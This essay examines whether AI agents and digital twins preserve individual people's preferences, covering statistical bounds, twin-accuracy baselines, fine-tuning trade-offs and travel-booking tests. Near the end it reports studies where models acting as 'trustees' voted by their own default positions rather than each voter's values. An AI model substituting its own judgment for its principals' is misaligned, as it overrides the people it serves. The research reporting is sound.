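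Ahn and colleagues did a shuffle of this kind on real data, using GPT-4.1's predictions of 1,728 people's survey answers. The predictions captured only 4.44% of the variation in how people's answers differed from the average answer to each question. The researchers then reassigned each person's predictions to another participant in the same study. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the figure never rose above 0.036%.

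### Runs that belong to nobody

In the example, every agent has a principal, so the pairs exist even if nobody has recorded them. Most comparisons of people with model runs have no such pairs. Mei and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 sessions with students' choices, but none of the sessions took place on behalf of a student. There is therefore no joint distribution to discover, the range from 20 to 100% doesn't apply, and it makes no sense to ask whether a particular session preserved a particular student's preference.

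Researchers could make up pairs, for example by listing the people and the runs and matching them line by line. If they sorted both lists so that A came first, agreement in the 60/60 case would be 100%. If they sorted one list in reverse, it would be 20%. Either figure would reflect only how the lists were sorted. A persona links a run to a particular person only if the researchers built it from that person's data and recorded whose data they used. A persona with just an age, a sex and a party fits many thousands of people equally well.

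Generic runs can show how often an agent's choices would agree with its customers' own when researchers know that the model receives no information about the customer. Suppose that a company gives all its customers the same agent with the same prompt, and that the prompt and any other input contain nothing about them. The agent's choice is then unrelated to the customer's own. If 60% of customers and 60% of runs choose A, about 52% of customers will receive the choice they would have made. The matching percentages don't help the customers, since an agent that always chose A would agree with 60% of them.

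### What a mismatch can show

Two charts that differ are more informative. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 people choose A, as before, but 850 of their agents do. Only 600 people wanted A, so at least 250 agents, or 25%, must have chosen A for someone who wanted B. In the formula, p is 0.60 and q is 0.85, so a lies between 0.45 and 0.60, and agreement is between 45% and 75%.

The charts also show that most of the harm falls on people who chose B. The 250 people all come from the 400 who chose B, so at least 62.5% of that group received the opposite of what they wanted, compared with at most 150 (25%) of the 600 who chose A.

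So matching charts can't confirm that everyone's preference survived, although a mismatch can refute it. This also holds with more than two options, where the smallest possible share of unlike pairs is the total variation distance between the two charts. In the Pew study, where each twin stood for one panel member, this distance was about 21% for the question on abortion. The charts alone therefore show that at least about 21% of the twins, by survey weight, gave a different answer from their panel member.

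For sums of money, the Wasserstein distance provides a similar minimum. Hung and colleagues write it as the average gap under the best possible pairing of people with agents. A distance of zero means that some pairing would match each person with an agent that chose the same amount, but the real pairing may be different. In the 60/60 example the distance is zero, but if only 200 of the real pairs agree, the other 800 people each received a choice 5 dollars away from their own, and the average gap is 4 dollars.

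The minimum of 25% depends on the assumption that the agents acted for the same people whose choices are in the other chart, and faced the same decision. If the 85% came from 1,000 generic runs, it would show that the model keeps the money more often than people do, but nobody would have received anything from those runs. If the agents acted for a different group of people, the gap could be harmless. People who hand such decisions to software might be keener to keep their money than people in general. If 85% of them wanted A, they could all have got what they wanted. Researchers can relax the assumption a little by drawing the people and the agents as separate random samples from one population of users. With 1,000 in each sample, the minimum for that population is 25%, give or take about 4 percentage points.

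### Older versions of the problem

Social scientists faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1950, many sociologists used figures about places to draw conclusions about the people who lived there. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used the 1930 US census to show how wrong such conclusions could be. Across the country's nine regions, the percentage of residents who were Black correlated at 0.946 with the percentage who were illiterate. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203.

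The regional percentages come from the totals of each region's table, while the individual correlation depends on the cells inside that table. Robinson pointed out that the totals do not determine the cells. New England, for example, had 6,702,000 residents aged ten or over, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. From these totals alone, the number of Black residents who were illiterate could be anywhere from 0 to 76,000. The census, which recorded both facts about each person, put the number at 4,000.

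A correlation across groups can even have the opposite sign from the correlation across individuals. Individual immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country, with a correlation of 0.118. Across the nine regions the correlation was −0.619, so regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, probably because immigrants had settled where nearly all the other residents could read. The regional correlations also depended on where the boundaries were. When Robinson used the 48 states instead of the nine regions, the first correlation fell from 0.946 to 0.773, although the individuals were the same. A correlation between a model's averages and people's averages across countries or survey questions has the same weakness, because it also describes groups of answers rather than the people who gave them.

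Economists met the problem again when they evaluated social programs. A randomized experiment gives the marginal distributions of Y(1) and Y(0), the outcomes with and without a program. *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* (Clements, Heckman and Smith, 1994) showed that unless everyone responds in the same way, even an ideal experiment generally determines only the average treatment effect, not the median effect or how the effects vary. The published version, *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (Heckman, Smith and Clements, 1997), reports that the classical bounds do little to narrow down how a program's effects are distributed.

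Djebbari and Smith studied PROGRESA, a program that paid poor rural families in Mexico if their children attended school regularly. The organizers chose at random which of about 500 villages would start first. Among boys aged 8 to 11, attendance was 61% in the villages that had started, about 2 percentage points higher than in the others. The program could have brought 2% of boys into school and driven practically none away, or brought in 40% and driven away 38%. The attendance figures fit both accounts equally well. Hardly anyone would believe the second, but ruling it out requires the further assumption that a payment for attending school seldom makes a boy leave.

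These economists had a harder problem in one respect than researchers who study delegation, because no boy can live through the same year both with and without the program. A researcher who studies delegation can record both the choice a person makes and the choice an agent makes for that person. Studies of delegation that report only two totals leave out these pairs of choices, which the researchers could have recorded.

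Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, extended the point to patterns within one person over time. In an example they cite, people who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. A pattern across people can thus be the reverse of the pattern within each of them.

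The researchers then looked for such differences in six existing data sets. In one, 78 people rated their moods four times a day for 30 days. When the researchers compared different people at the same point in the series, depressed mood and worry correlated at 0.71 on average. When they followed one person at a time, the average correlation was 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.22 from person to person. Some of that variation is chance, and moods also carry over from one rating to the next. But after the researchers removed the carry-over, the standard deviation was still 0.21, and chance would produce only about 0.08 with that many ratings. So people do differ in how closely their worry and depressed mood are related. Across all six data sets, correlations varied two to four times as much from person to person as the group's correlations did from one time point to another.

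The averages, by contrast, agreed for 14 of the 15 measures. This agreement is weak evidence of anything, because the researchers calculated both sets of averages from largely the same table of ratings, summing it person by person in one case and moment by moment in the other. The averages would have agreed however much the individuals differed.

An agent can make this mistake when it applies a pattern found across people to the one person it acts for. People who book expensive flights also tend to book expensive hotels, mostly because they have more money. But a traveler with a fixed budget who has just paid a lot for a flight needs a cheaper hotel than usual. If her agent follows the general pattern, it will book an expensive one, even if the agents' hotel spending as a group matches the travelers'.

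### Attempts to narrow the range

The bounds are wide because 60% is close to an even split. If 98% of people and 98% of their agents choose A, at least 96% of people must have an agent that makes the same choice they do. For a question on which nearly everyone agrees, that may be all a company needs to know. But the minimum is high because most people want the same thing. In a group of 1,000, 20 people chose B, and their agents may all have chosen B or all have chosen A. The charts do not show how many of those agents chose B, and these 20 people are the ones for whom it matters most whether an agent follows its principal or the majority.

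A second objection is that the lower limit of 20% is implausible. For agreement to be that low, 400 people who wanted A would have to receive B while all 400 who wanted B received A, and it is hard to think of a cause for this. Djebbari and Smith likewise dismiss the corresponding case for social programs, in which those who do best with the program would do worst without it. It seems reasonable to assume that people who choose A are at least as likely to have an agent that chooses A as people who choose B are. In the 60/60 case, this assumption raises the minimum from 20 to 52%. But the remaining range still runs from an agent that ignores its principal to one that always follows its principal, so the assumption does not settle which kind of agent people have.

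A stronger assumption narrows the range to a single value. Suppose delegation preserves ranks, so that the person who gives the most has the agent that gives the most, the person in the middle has the agent in the middle, and so on. Djebbari and Smith consider this a useful approximation for some programs, especially those with modest effects on most participants. If earnings depend mainly on one skill, the people who would earn the most without a training course will probably also earn the most after it. Clements and colleagues found that they had to assume a strong positive relationship of this kind to get plausible results from a job-training experiment.

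In the 60/60 case, preserved ranks mean that everyone who chose A has an agent that chose A, so agreement is 100%. This is the first column of the table, but we arrive at it by assuming that ranks are preserved, without any new data. For earnings, there is at least an independent reason to expect ranks to persist, since a worker takes the same skills into both situations. An agent is linked to its principal only through the information it receives about that person and how well it uses that information. To justify the assumption, researchers would have to show that agents follow their principals' preferences, which is what they wanted to find out.

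Information about subgroups is more useful because it adds facts. Suppose the 1,000 people form two equal groups. In the first, 90% of people and 90% of their agents choose A, and in the second, 30% of each do. Overall, 60% of both people and agents still choose A, but the bounds now apply to each group separately.

| | People and agents choosing A | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if unrelated within the group |
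|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 90% | 80% | 82% |
| Second group | 30% | 40% | 58% |
| Both groups, using group figures | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Both groups, using only the total | 60% | 20% | 52% |

Knowing which group each agent's principal belongs to raises the minimum agreement from 20 to 60%, but researchers can't get this information from two separate sets of answers alone. The higher minimum also mostly protects typical members. If agreement is at its minimum, all 200 people who differ from most of their group (50 in the first and 150 in the second) and 200 others receive the opposite of what they wanted.

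As in a poll, results broken down by group can also reveal errors that cancel out in the total. If 70% of the agents in the first group and 50% in the second choose A, the overall share is still 60%, but at least 20% of people have an agent that chose differently from them.

Researchers can divide the groups further by age, income, past choices or anything else that predicts what people choose. Each division that makes the groups more uniform narrows the range, which shrinks to a single value if everyone in a group makes the same choice and all their agents agree with one another too. People with the same recorded traits seldom agree that completely. Dividing them into groups of one always works, because researchers then compare each person's choice with the choice of that person's agent.

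## Tying each run to a real person: what digital twin studies measure

Digital twin studies make this person-by-person comparison with survey answers. They use a paired design, recording each person's choice alongside the choice of the twin or agent tied to that person. In the largest studies so far, the twins' answers were often close to people's but poorly reflected the differences between individuals.

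### How researchers build a twin

Most digital twins are ordinary language models rather than separate models for each person. Researchers put what they know about one person into the prompt and add a new question. In the best-known example, Park, Zou and colleagues built agents for 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. Their paper, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, first appeared in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, an AI system conducted the interviews, and each transcript ran to about 6,500 words.

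Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, used questionnaires instead. In early 2025 they paid 2,058 Americans to complete four surveys that took about two and a half hours in total. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning, economic games and well-known experiments on biased judgment. The fourth survey repeated 88 earlier questions, which shows how consistently people answer. The data set, called Twin-2K-500, is public.

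Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (published in *Science Advances* in 2026), invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share an article or apply for a job, and the researchers preregistered all of them. Each person's twin answered the same questions. The twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

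### High accuracy without knowing the person

The usual score for a twin is one minus its average miss, as a share of the scale:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between twin and person) / (range of the scale)

A scale from 1 to 7 has a range of 6, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

This score, like a simple count of matches, can be high even if the twin contains no information about the person. If 30% of people answer 4, 25% each answer 3 and 5, and 10% each answer 2 and 6, then a program that answers 4 for everyone misses by 0.9 points on average and scores 0.85.

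Peng and colleagues also ran the model with less information to see how much the personal records contributed. The table shows each version's accuracy and its correlation with people's answers, which measures whether people with higher answers also have twins with higher answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
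| None, answers from the model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers scored 0.629. Giving the model the full record raised its score by only 0.014 compared with giving it no personal information. The difference in accuracy between giving it the full record and giving it 14 demographic facts was small enough to be due to chance.

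Ahn and colleagues added a baseline that ignores the person. For each question, they predicted that everyone would give the item mean, calculated from other participants' answers. This baseline was more accurate than the language model in all four data sets they examined. The table gives accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The definition of accuracy differs between data sets, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

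| Data set and model | Language model | Item mean for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| New studies by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Survey on the 2016 US election, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 social science experiments, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The item mean serves here as a baseline. It ignores the individual and still scores 76.9, so a twin's score of 75.8 is no evidence that the twin captures anything about that person. The item mean can't replace a twin on a new question, because nobody can calculate it until people have answered.

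Chen and colleagues compared four language models with a lookup table built from real survey answers, which predicts that each person will give the most common answer among people with the same demographics. The language models had the same demographic details, and on the American questions they at best matched the table. They were less accurate than standard statistical models trained on the survey data. On the World Values Survey, the language models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table, and they still scored lower when near misses earned partial credit. The prompts contained only demographics, so these results don't show how twins with longer records would do.

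### What the 85% claim is relative to

The strongest earlier claim for twins came from Park and colleagues, who reported that their agents reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey with 85% accuracy. This means the agents were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves, who answered the same questions again two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers and their agents match 68%, the relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. The adjustment is reasonable because people don't reproduce their own answers perfectly, so a twin shouldn't be expected to either.

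A revised version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* gives relative accuracies of 83% for agents built from interviews, 82% for those built from surveys and 86% for those built from both. Agents given only demographic facts reached 74%. The 9-point gap between the interview and demographic agents is better evidence than the 83% that personal information helped. The gap was about 15 points in the earlier version, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) treats as the best available estimate of what an interview adds. The agents did less well outside the survey, with relative accuracies of 80% for personality and 66% for economic games, according to Kinzinger and Hartmann.

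Dividing by people's own consistency does not remove the problem with raw accuracy. Toubia and colleagues reported a relative accuracy of about 88% for their twins. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that calculation, the twins scored 89.0% and the item mean scored 92.6%. Park and colleagues did not report an item-mean comparison, and others cannot easily add one because the data are not public. Peng and colleagues also point out that the result is hard to evaluate without knowing how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. An agent could easily answer a question about church attendance, for example, if the person had talked about going to church every Sunday.

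### Telling one person from another

Calculating the correlation across people separately for each question avoids this problem. Predicting the mean answer for everyone gets no credit on this measure, because the predictions don't vary from person to person. In the new studies, the twins with full records reached an average correlation of 0.197. A correlation of that size explains roughly 4% of the variation among people (0.197 squared).

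Part of the 0.197 correlation may come from differences in question wording rather than from personal information. Participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers changed with the version, so even the model without personal information had a correlation of 0.080. Stojanov (2026), in *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, compared people with their personas on 91 psychological constructs and found similarly low average correlations, from 0.08 to 0.29 depending on the persona.

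Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each participant. A model scores higher on this measure if it predicts which statements most people agree with. For the twins in the new studies, Ahn and colleagues found that a twin's answers had an average correlation of 0.350 with the person's own answers across questions. The item means, which are the same for everyone, had an average correlation of 0.415 with the person's answers.

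A full record can improve the correlation without making the answers more accurate. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins given the full records might answer 3 and 5. Each twin would still be one point off, but the two would be in the right order. On the actual question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Full records would therefore help a company find out which customers feel least in control, but would add very little to its estimate of how a particular customer feels.

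Peng and colleagues also tried the newer models GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation of any version was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero. Several generations of models have appeared since, and current ones may perform differently.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins differed from people. First, the twins stayed too close to the model's default answers. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was 0.175 away from the answer the model gave without personal information, but 0.252 away from the answer of the person it represented.

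The twins' answers also reflected stereotypes. Although the twins' prompts contained hundreds of the person's other answers, their responses were closest to those of twins given only demographic facts, at a distance of 0.132. These comparisons make the twins look somewhat worse than they are, because people's answers contain random variation that no twin could reproduce. Even a very good twin might therefore be closer to another version of the same model than to its person.

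The third distortion is that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A company that relied on the twins would misjudge its poorer customers more often, and it could not tell this from the average accuracy for all customers.

The fourth is a consistent slant in opinion. Compared with people's answers, the twins' answers showed more trust in others, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more favorable views of technology. For example, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and described targeted advertising as less intrusive.

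Finally, the twins' answers were too rational and too well informed, as in the Pew study, where almost all the twins answered correctly about what the First Amendment protects. The twins also lacked some common biases. They showed no default effect (the tendency to keep whatever option is already selected) in a new experiment but a strong one in a classic experiment, probably because the classic result was in the model's training data. A test that uses only famous experiments would have missed this problem.

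### Three splits of an answer

A correlation may be low because the twin misses something lasting about the person, or because the person's answers are too changeable to predict. Ahn and colleagues separated these causes by splitting each answer three times.

Suppose a woman answers 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the item mean is 60. The first split separates the item mean from her deviation, which is 20. The second separates the lasting part of the deviation, called the stable signal, from noise. If she would answer 75 on average when asked many times, the stable signal is 15 and the noise is 5. The third split divides the stable signal into the person signal, which is her general tendency to answer above or below average, and the person-by-item signal, which is particular to this question. If she usually answers 5 points above average, then:

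80 = 60 (item mean) + 5 (person signal) + 10 (person-by-item signal) + 5 (noise)

Her liking for jazz or dislike of cilantro, compared with other people's, would be part of the person-by-item signal.

One answer can't show how much of a deviation is noise, but two answers from each of many people can. The stable signal is the same both times, while the noise changes. If S is the variance of the stable signal and N the variance of the noise, the correlation between people's first and second deviations is

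r = S / (S + N)

Across 49 repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, which people answered about four weeks apart, this correlation was 0.612, so 61.2% of the variation in deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise. Ahn and colleagues call 61.2% the test-retest ceiling because a twin that captured every person's stable signal perfectly could explain no more than that. The true ceiling may be somewhat lower, since people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent.

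Most of the stable differences between people's answers were specific to the question. The person-by-item signal accounted for 54.8 percentage points of the variation and the person signal for only 6.4. A twin that captured only who tends to give high answers in general would therefore miss most of these differences.

The twins' predictions explained 5.28% of the variation in deviations, about 9% of the possible maximum. Noise can't be the main reason the figure is so low, because a person's own answer from a month earlier also contains noise, yet by the same measure it would explain about 37% (the square of 0.612), or seven times as much.

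The corresponding figure for the new studies by Peng and colleagues is 4.44%. It almost disappeared when Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions, so this small amount was information about the individuals. At a temperature of zero, the variation explained by the model rose with the length of the record, from 0.10% without personal information to 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the full record. The full record doubled the individual information in the answers compared with demographic facts, but this improvement barely shows in the accuracy scores.

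In the review by Ahn and colleagues, even the 6 papers that tested predictions against each participant's own answers did not report the item-mean baseline. Those papers all favor simulated respondents, so they represent the evidence offered for the method, not the whole field.

### A wider spread with less information

Fine-tuning provides the clearest evidence that a model can match a distribution better but individuals worse. Ahn and colleagues scored the GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned, as well as a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, that Toubia and colleagues had trained in a similar way. The table gives the spread as a percentage of the human spread for a typical question. The signal is how much of the person-by-item signal the model recovered, in percentage points of the variation in deviations. The last row gives the average error in the item means on a 0-to-100 scale.

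| | GPT-4.1, before | GPT-4.1, after | GPT-4.1-mini, before | GPT-4.1-mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 63 | 93 | 58 | 72 |
| Signal recovered | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| Error in item means | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's answers varied nearly as much as human answers do, but more of that variation failed to match real differences between people. The model recovered less than half as much of what was particular to each person, and its averages were much further from people's. A researcher who checked only the spread would have missed this and concluded that fine-tuning had almost solved the problem of twins that are too alike.

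A little algebra shows why the two goals can conflict. Suppose a twin's average answer to a question is right. Let s be the spread of the twins' answers as a share of the human spread, and r the correlation between the twins' answers and people's. The average squared error, relative to that of giving everyone the item mean, is

relative error = 1 + s² − 2rs

With a correlation of 0.2, close to what Peng and colleagues found, a spread of 0.6 gives a relative error of 1.12, which is 12% worse than the item mean. Widening the spread to 0.9 without improving the correlation raises the relative error to 1.45. The error is smallest when s equals r, so these twins would predict individuals best if their answers varied only a fifth as much as people's, and even then their error would be only 4% below that of the item mean.

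A pollster would have no use for answers that uniform. Even perfect knowledge of people's stable preferences would not completely remove the conflict. At the retest ceiling of 61.2%, the correlation would be about 0.78, so the best predictions for individuals would still vary only 78% as much as people's answers. The rest of the spread in people's answers is noise, which a silicon sample has to include to reproduce the bar chart. But adding random noise to a prediction for a particular person makes it worse.

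Not all fine-tuning has the same effect. Training on varied behavioral data improved both kinds of score in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also followed instructions less well than the original, which may have contributed to its errors.

A fine-tuned model may also do well only on the studies it was trained on. One version of Qwen 2.5 was fine-tuned on human answers from 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.57% of the variation in deviations in those experiments, but only 0.73% in 40 others. Without this training, GPT-4o-mini explained 1.50% in the first set and 1.77% in the second. The fine-tuned model therefore lost its advantage on new studies, where a twin would be useful.

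### Missing facts and newer methods

Twins may do badly because their records lack the relevant facts. A personality test reveals little about whether someone likes cilantro, however many questions it has. The results from Twin-2K-500 fit this explanation. Its records included party and ideology, which are more relevant to government policy than to most other topics. On ten questions about people's own support for government policies, the twins recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of stable person-by-item signal. On the 29 questions outside the policy task, they recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points.

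This advantage may not extend to politics as a whole. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others, and higher ones on outcomes related to personality and cooperation.

The records also contained information that the language models did not use well. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the records behind the personas. In Twin-2K-500, it explained 15.35% of the variation in deviations, compared with 5.28% for the language model. In the new studies, the figures were 9.00% and 4.44%. The regression had an advantage, because it learned from other participants' answers how the records relate to each question, while the language model had no such answers. But the comparison shows that a better method could extract more from the same records. The regression's 15.35% is still only a quarter of the retest ceiling. If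 the regression captured most of the information in the records, closing the rest of the gap will require different information about people.

The strongest evidence for better twins comes from Kinzinger and Hartmann. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey with more than 900 questions and answers per person in 2023 alone. They built twins of 500 people and tested them on 183 questions that they had left out of the records. Their best version reached a correlation of 0.590 across people, three times the figure in the studies by Peng and colleagues. Predicting the average answer to each question for everyone could not produce this correlation, so the twins did distinguish between people. More information about each person improved the twins, although the last quarter of the information added less.

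The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. The panel covers subjects such as employment, family and household equipment, where one answer often follows from another. If a person's record mentions two young children, the twin can predict a good deal about the household without any information about the person's preferences. Peng and colleagues tested their twins on new studies, many with unfamiliar material. The two results, like those on the policy questions, suggest that twins work best when the record contains something close to the answer.

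Some other claims of progress rest on weaker evidence. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) reports an accuracy of 0.775 for Anacreon, a commercial system trained on public writing, and calls this the best result so far. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the item mean reached 76.9 out of 100 on the same kind of accuracy score. Scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable, and Anacreon's score does not show how well the system distinguishes individuals. A correlation across people for each question would be more informative.

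### Predicting an answer and acting for someone

Peng and colleagues mention negotiating, working and dating on someone's behalf as possible uses of digital twins. Each twin in these studies only predicted how its person would answer a question that the person also answered. The prediction had no consequences for that person, who had not told the twin what they wanted.

A model that would make a poor twin of a person could still follow her instructions as an agent, because she can tell it what she wants. If she says "keep all 10 dollars", the agent learns something that her answers to 500 other questions might not reveal. An accurate twin could also fail as an agent. If a woman who usually overspends asks an agent to keep her within a budget, it should not buy exactly what she would have bought.

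## What it means for a preference to survive delegation

A delegated decision has four stages. A person wants something, she tells the agent, the agent chooses, and the choice leads to a result. Her preference can get lost at any stage, although she may still get what she wanted.

### From a wish to a booked flight

Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a flight to a friend's wedding, and three flights are available. She would pay about 20 dollars to avoid an hour of layover, so the last column adds 20 dollars to the price for each hour. By that measure, B suits her best, followed by C and A.

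| Flight | Price | Layover | Price plus waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $410 | 11 hours | $630 |
| B | $460 | 2 hours | $500 |
| C | $520 | None | $520 |

Delegation can go wrong because she hasn't thought about everything that matters to her. She might not consider luggage, for example, until she sees a fare that includes a suitcase. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests in which agents shop and book travel for simulated users, includes preferences that the user reveals only after the agent mentions the relevant feature.

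She may also leave something out of her instructions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveler who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which she never thought to rule out. With the same instruction, the woman going to the wedding would get flight A. Other people only hint at what they want. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on simulated travelers who might, for instance, hint that they want direct flights by mentioning how full their schedules are.

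Even with good instructions, the agent can choose badly. If she asks for a low price without a long layover, it might treat two hours as long and book C. If it books B instead, a delay could still make her miss her connection, but the choice would have matched her preference. A test of whether preferences survive delegation should compare choices rather than results, because results also depend on chance.

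An agent can also book the right flight by luck. If she asks for the cheapest flight and A has just sold out, the agent books B, although it would have booked A an hour earlier. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws a related distinction between agreeing with an adviser's decision and agreeing with its reasoning. Researchers can detect lucky matches by changing the options and checking whether the agent's choice changes as the person's would. The travel tasks in *AcCoRD* guard against luck in a similar way. Some travelers want something that no option provides, and they reveal what they would accept instead only if the agent tells them about the problem. The list of options includes a decoy that meets all their other wishes, so an agent that never raises the problem can't tell the decoy from the right option.

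The best agent in these travel tasks, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, earned 81% of the available points for meeting travelers' wishes. But it met every wish in only 21% of the tasks, which contained about 11 wishes on average. In the earlier tests by Qian and colleagues, models met all of a traveler's wishes about 20% of the time. Newer models may do better. In both sets of tests, the researchers wrote the travelers' preferences themselves, so they knew exactly what each traveler wanted. Researchers who test with real people first have to decide what counts as a correct result.

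### Three standards for a delegated choice

Researchers can't simply use an answer key, because economic decisions often have no answer that is correct for everyone, as He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, point out. There are at least three possible standards:

- Same choice: the agent chooses what the person would have chosen.
- Same trade-offs: the agent ranks the options as she does and gives up one thing for another at the same rate.
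- Endorsement: she would approve of the choice after thinking it over with the relevant facts.

An agent can make the same choice as the woman without making the same trade-offs. If it values an hour of her time at 25 dollars instead of 20, it will also book flight B. But if the price of C fell to 505 dollars, the agent would switch to C, while she would still prefer B. Researchers need several choices with different prices and layovers to notice the difference.

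The standards differ more sharply when people make mistakes. Suppose a traveler with two suitcases compares a fare of 430 dollars plus 45 dollars per suitcase with a fare of 490 dollars that includes both. She adds wrongly and picks the first, which costs 520 dollars. Her agent would meet the same-choice standard only by repeating the mistake. The other two standards favor the cheaper fare, and avoiding such mistakes is one of the main reasons to use an agent. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) distinguish how closely an agent's values match the principal's from how accurate its beliefs are. An accurate agent can be worth using even if its values differ somewhat, like a financial adviser who charges more than the client would like. The same-choice standard can't make this distinction, because it counts a different choice as a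 mismatch whether the agent corrected the traveler's sum or disregarded her time.

But it isn't always clear what counts as a mistake. Someone may prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. Expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, rules out this combination because the second pair of options is the first with both chances divided by four. People often choose this way, and Ellis and Huang included questions designed to reveal it. An agent that always followed the theory might correct a slip or override a genuine liking for certainty. The only way to tell which is to show the person the inconsistency and ask whether she stands by her choices.

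If a person is indifferent between two flights and would toss a coin to choose, her agent will match her choice only half the time, whatever it does. The same-choice standard counts these mismatches as failures, even though she doesn't mind which flight she gets. The other two standards count either flight as a success. Indifference can still matter for a whole population. If the agents of 10,000 indifferent travelers all book the same airline, no traveler is worse off, but a rival airline may lose thousands of customers.

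Other people, like the overspender who wants help keeping to a budget, want an agent that behaves differently from them. A woman selling a used car may know that she gives in too quickly and want her agent to hold out for longer. Whether holding out fits her trade-offs depends on why she gives in. If she dislikes haggling, the agent spares her from it and can hold out for the price she wants. If she gives in because she feels sorry for the buyer, a tougher agent ignores something she cares about. She might endorse either kind of agent, so researchers have to ask her.

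People seem to behave differently when they act through an agent. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes research in which people bargained more fairly through agents they had programmed, and other research in which delegation led to more selfish behavior and even cheating. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that people want an agent to do what they would do themselves. They can record both what participants choose and what they want their agents to choose.

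The same-choice standard is still the most practical starting point because researchers can observe choices directly. But the hard cases show that a mismatch is only a possible sign of harm, so researchers also have to ask how much the difference matters and whether the person stands by her own choice.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long debated a similar question about elected representatives. A delegate votes as the constituents would, while a trustee votes for what the trustee thinks is best for them. In 1774, Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his own judgment for their opinion would betray them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to language models.

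An agent that tries to make the same choice as its principal is a delegate. An agent that aims for its principal's endorsement is closer to a trustee, though a trustee may also do what it judges to be good for someone who would never agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of extrapolated volition, which lies between them, would have AI follow the values people would hold if they were better informed and more rational and had more time to think.

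Fulay and colleagues had four language models vote on policies for 100 fictional Americans. As a delegate, a model predicted each person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well voting yes or no would serve the person. In one version, it gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the scores into a total:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

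Here u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ is the score for the last five. The option with the higher total won. If α is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present, and if α is close to 0, it hardly counts.

On policies that divide experts, trustees that gave weight to the long term moved towards the model's default position, which is how it voted with no information about a voter. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. A trustee that many people share could therefore vote much the same way for all of them, whatever their values.

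On policies where experts largely agree, the trustees moved closer to the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues present this as a possible benefit. But the models' default positions matched the experts' on all these policies, so the trustees may have moved towards their defaults again. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could ask them whether they endorsed the result.

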